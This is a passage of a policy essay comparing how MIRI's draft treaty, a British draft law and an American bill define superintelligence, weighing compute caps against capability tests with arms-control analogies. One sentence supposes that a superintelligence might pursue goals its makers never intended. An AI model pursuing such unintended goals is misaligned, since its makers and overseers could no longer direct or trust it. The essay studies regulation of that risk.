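This trade-off exists because scientists can't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its training plan. If research made that possible, drafters could limit abilities directly, as MIRI's researchers would prefer, and still check compliance in advance. Until then, the most practical improvement is to revise the compute limits often. MIRI's draft provides for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to find out whether the limits need to change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

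Frequent correction also reduces certainty for developers, and providing that certainty was a large part of the reason for using a number. A company that starts a six-month training run needs to know that the run will still be legal when it finishes, and it can be less sure of that if one official can change the number overnight.

### Purpose and quantity in arms control

Arms control has long used both methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention mainly bans by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner wants it for a permitted purpose and holds a suitable amount. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine, but putting it in an artillery shell is illegal. Drafters did not have to list every poison, and a newly invented nerve agent is illegal from the start. But inspectors cannot observe purpose directly, so the convention also limits quantities. A country may hold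 no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for uses such as medical research and protection against attack.

Nuclear treaties between the superpowers relied more on counting. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, so nobody had to decide whether a particular missile was for attack or defence.

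Such treaties have been shaped before by what the parties could detect. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but permitted them underground, where they were hard to detect, and governments continued testing there. Limits on quantity also encourage people to build right up to them. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, navies built a generation of ships at or near that size and put as much fighting power into them as they could. Building the efficient model, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, is the same response to a limit on compute.

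MIRI's draft combines the methods by inferring an illegal purpose from an excessive quantity. This is sensible, since a ban that depended on the developer's intentions would be especially weak against superintelligence. Chlorine does nothing until somebody uses it, but a superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended, and their good intentions would then be no protection. The British draft understandably rejects good intentions as a defence.

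The comparison with nuclear material is less helpful for choosing a numerical limit on AI. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope U-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so inspectors have a wide gap in which to set a limit. Scher notes that AI has no such gap, because making a system more powerful tends to make it more dangerous. He adds that governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. A limit on AI would therefore restrict ordinary businesses far more than a limit on warheads does.

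### Using several definitions at once

Every definition misses something, so the more detailed texts use several. MIRI's cap permits the efficient model, but other parts of the draft would stop it. Training the model takes more than 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would have to approve the run, and they could approve only techniques on an official list. Algorithms 550 times as efficient as today's would be unlikely to be on that list. The draft's separate restrictions on research would probably have made inventing them illegal too.

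The British draft covers the science system in a similar way. The system could not overpower the police or the army, but the draft's list of skills includes designing dangerous viruses without meaningful human direction. The rules on skills do not depend on compute, so they treat the public model and the efficient model alike. The research model could still avoid the ban on automated research if a person approved every material stage beforehand. But the laboratory could face prosecution under the rules on skills if the research model's experiments made a model much better at breaking into networks unaided.

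These additions fill real gaps, but they also bring a lot of harmless work under the law. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. Members would also need authorisation to sell a country outside the treaty any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, a standard that manufacturers reached around 2011, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI. This could cover processors for phones and cars. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may also be too broad, and want to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

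The British draft has an equally broad starting point. Any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify counts as AI, and ministers could add further resources, skills and research aims to the list of precursors. Some provisions limit the effects of this breadth. The minister would have to explain to Parliament how each required precaution addresses a particular threat, and review that explanation at least every six months. Developers who reported an accidental result could get protection from prosecution if they had taken the prescribed measures. Individuals would also have a defence, but only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in forbidden work, could not reasonably have known they might be doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

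How far the American bill reaches depends on what happens when a system shows one of its six listed traits. According to Stan, the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Roll Call and Reason both describe a ban on systems with that trait. If the traits only prompt an examination, a mistake costs a developer some time. If each is enough for a ban, mistakes add up. Suppose that each trait wrongly covers 5 per cent of harmless systems, and that the errors are independent. The share of harmless systems that the bill would ban is then

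1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26 per cent.

The real share would be lower if the same systems tended to have several traits, as general models probably do. But general models are also the systems most people use.

A ban would cover fewer harmless systems if it required two signs of danger, such as a large training run and skill at hacking. However, it would again miss the efficient model, which has the hacking skill but did not have a large training run.

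### Politics as the explanation

A sceptic could reply that the authors chose words their audiences would accept and came up with these reasons afterwards. Some of the evidence supports this. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a draft bill proposing a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Among its reasons, the bill quoted the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Six months later, with no obvious change in his concern, Sanders introduced a permanent ban on superintelligence itself, which dropped the conditions of scientific agreement and public support.

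Data centres are a good political target because voters can see them, and Axios reports that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose them. They are very easy to check, but they are a very inaccurate proxy for superintelligence. A moratorium on construction would block a new data centre meant only to run finished models, while still letting a developer train any model in an existing one.

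The superintelligence bill has also attracted supporters who want different things. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Both men support the bill, but neither statement is an argument for a permanent ban. The bill's sponsors know it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, so they can use broad wording to gain allies now and leave arguments about its exact meaning for later.

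The British case is similar. The compute caps in Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty and his later plan differ by a factor of a thousand, and the British draft from ControlAI, with which he is connected, has no cap. If the definition depended only on what the drafters feared, these three texts should be more alike.

Politics explains much less about MIRI's draft. The draft calls restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and acknowledges that no government is ready to adopt the agreement. A draft meant above all to please an audience would have dropped the research ban first, but this one keeps it because the cap would soon fail without it. The draft does concede to political reality by letting existing chips survive under inspection, which makes the treaty less severe but doesn't change what it bans.

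The American and British bills define superintelligence by what it can do, while the treaty relies on counting operations. This difference is larger than any between the two bills, as one would expect if the definition depends on who has to check it. British inspectors can demand access to a laboratory in London, but Chinese inspectors would need the United States to agree before they could enter one in California. Legal tradition is another weak explanation, because it should make the American bill differ most from the British one, yet the second definition in the sponsors' summary of the American bill is very close to section 3 of the British draft.

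The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the United States and China gave each other's inspectors lasting access to their laboratories. Treaty drafters concerned mainly with verification would start to replace limits on operations with tests of ability, while those concerned mainly with their audiences would have no particular reason to change the definition.
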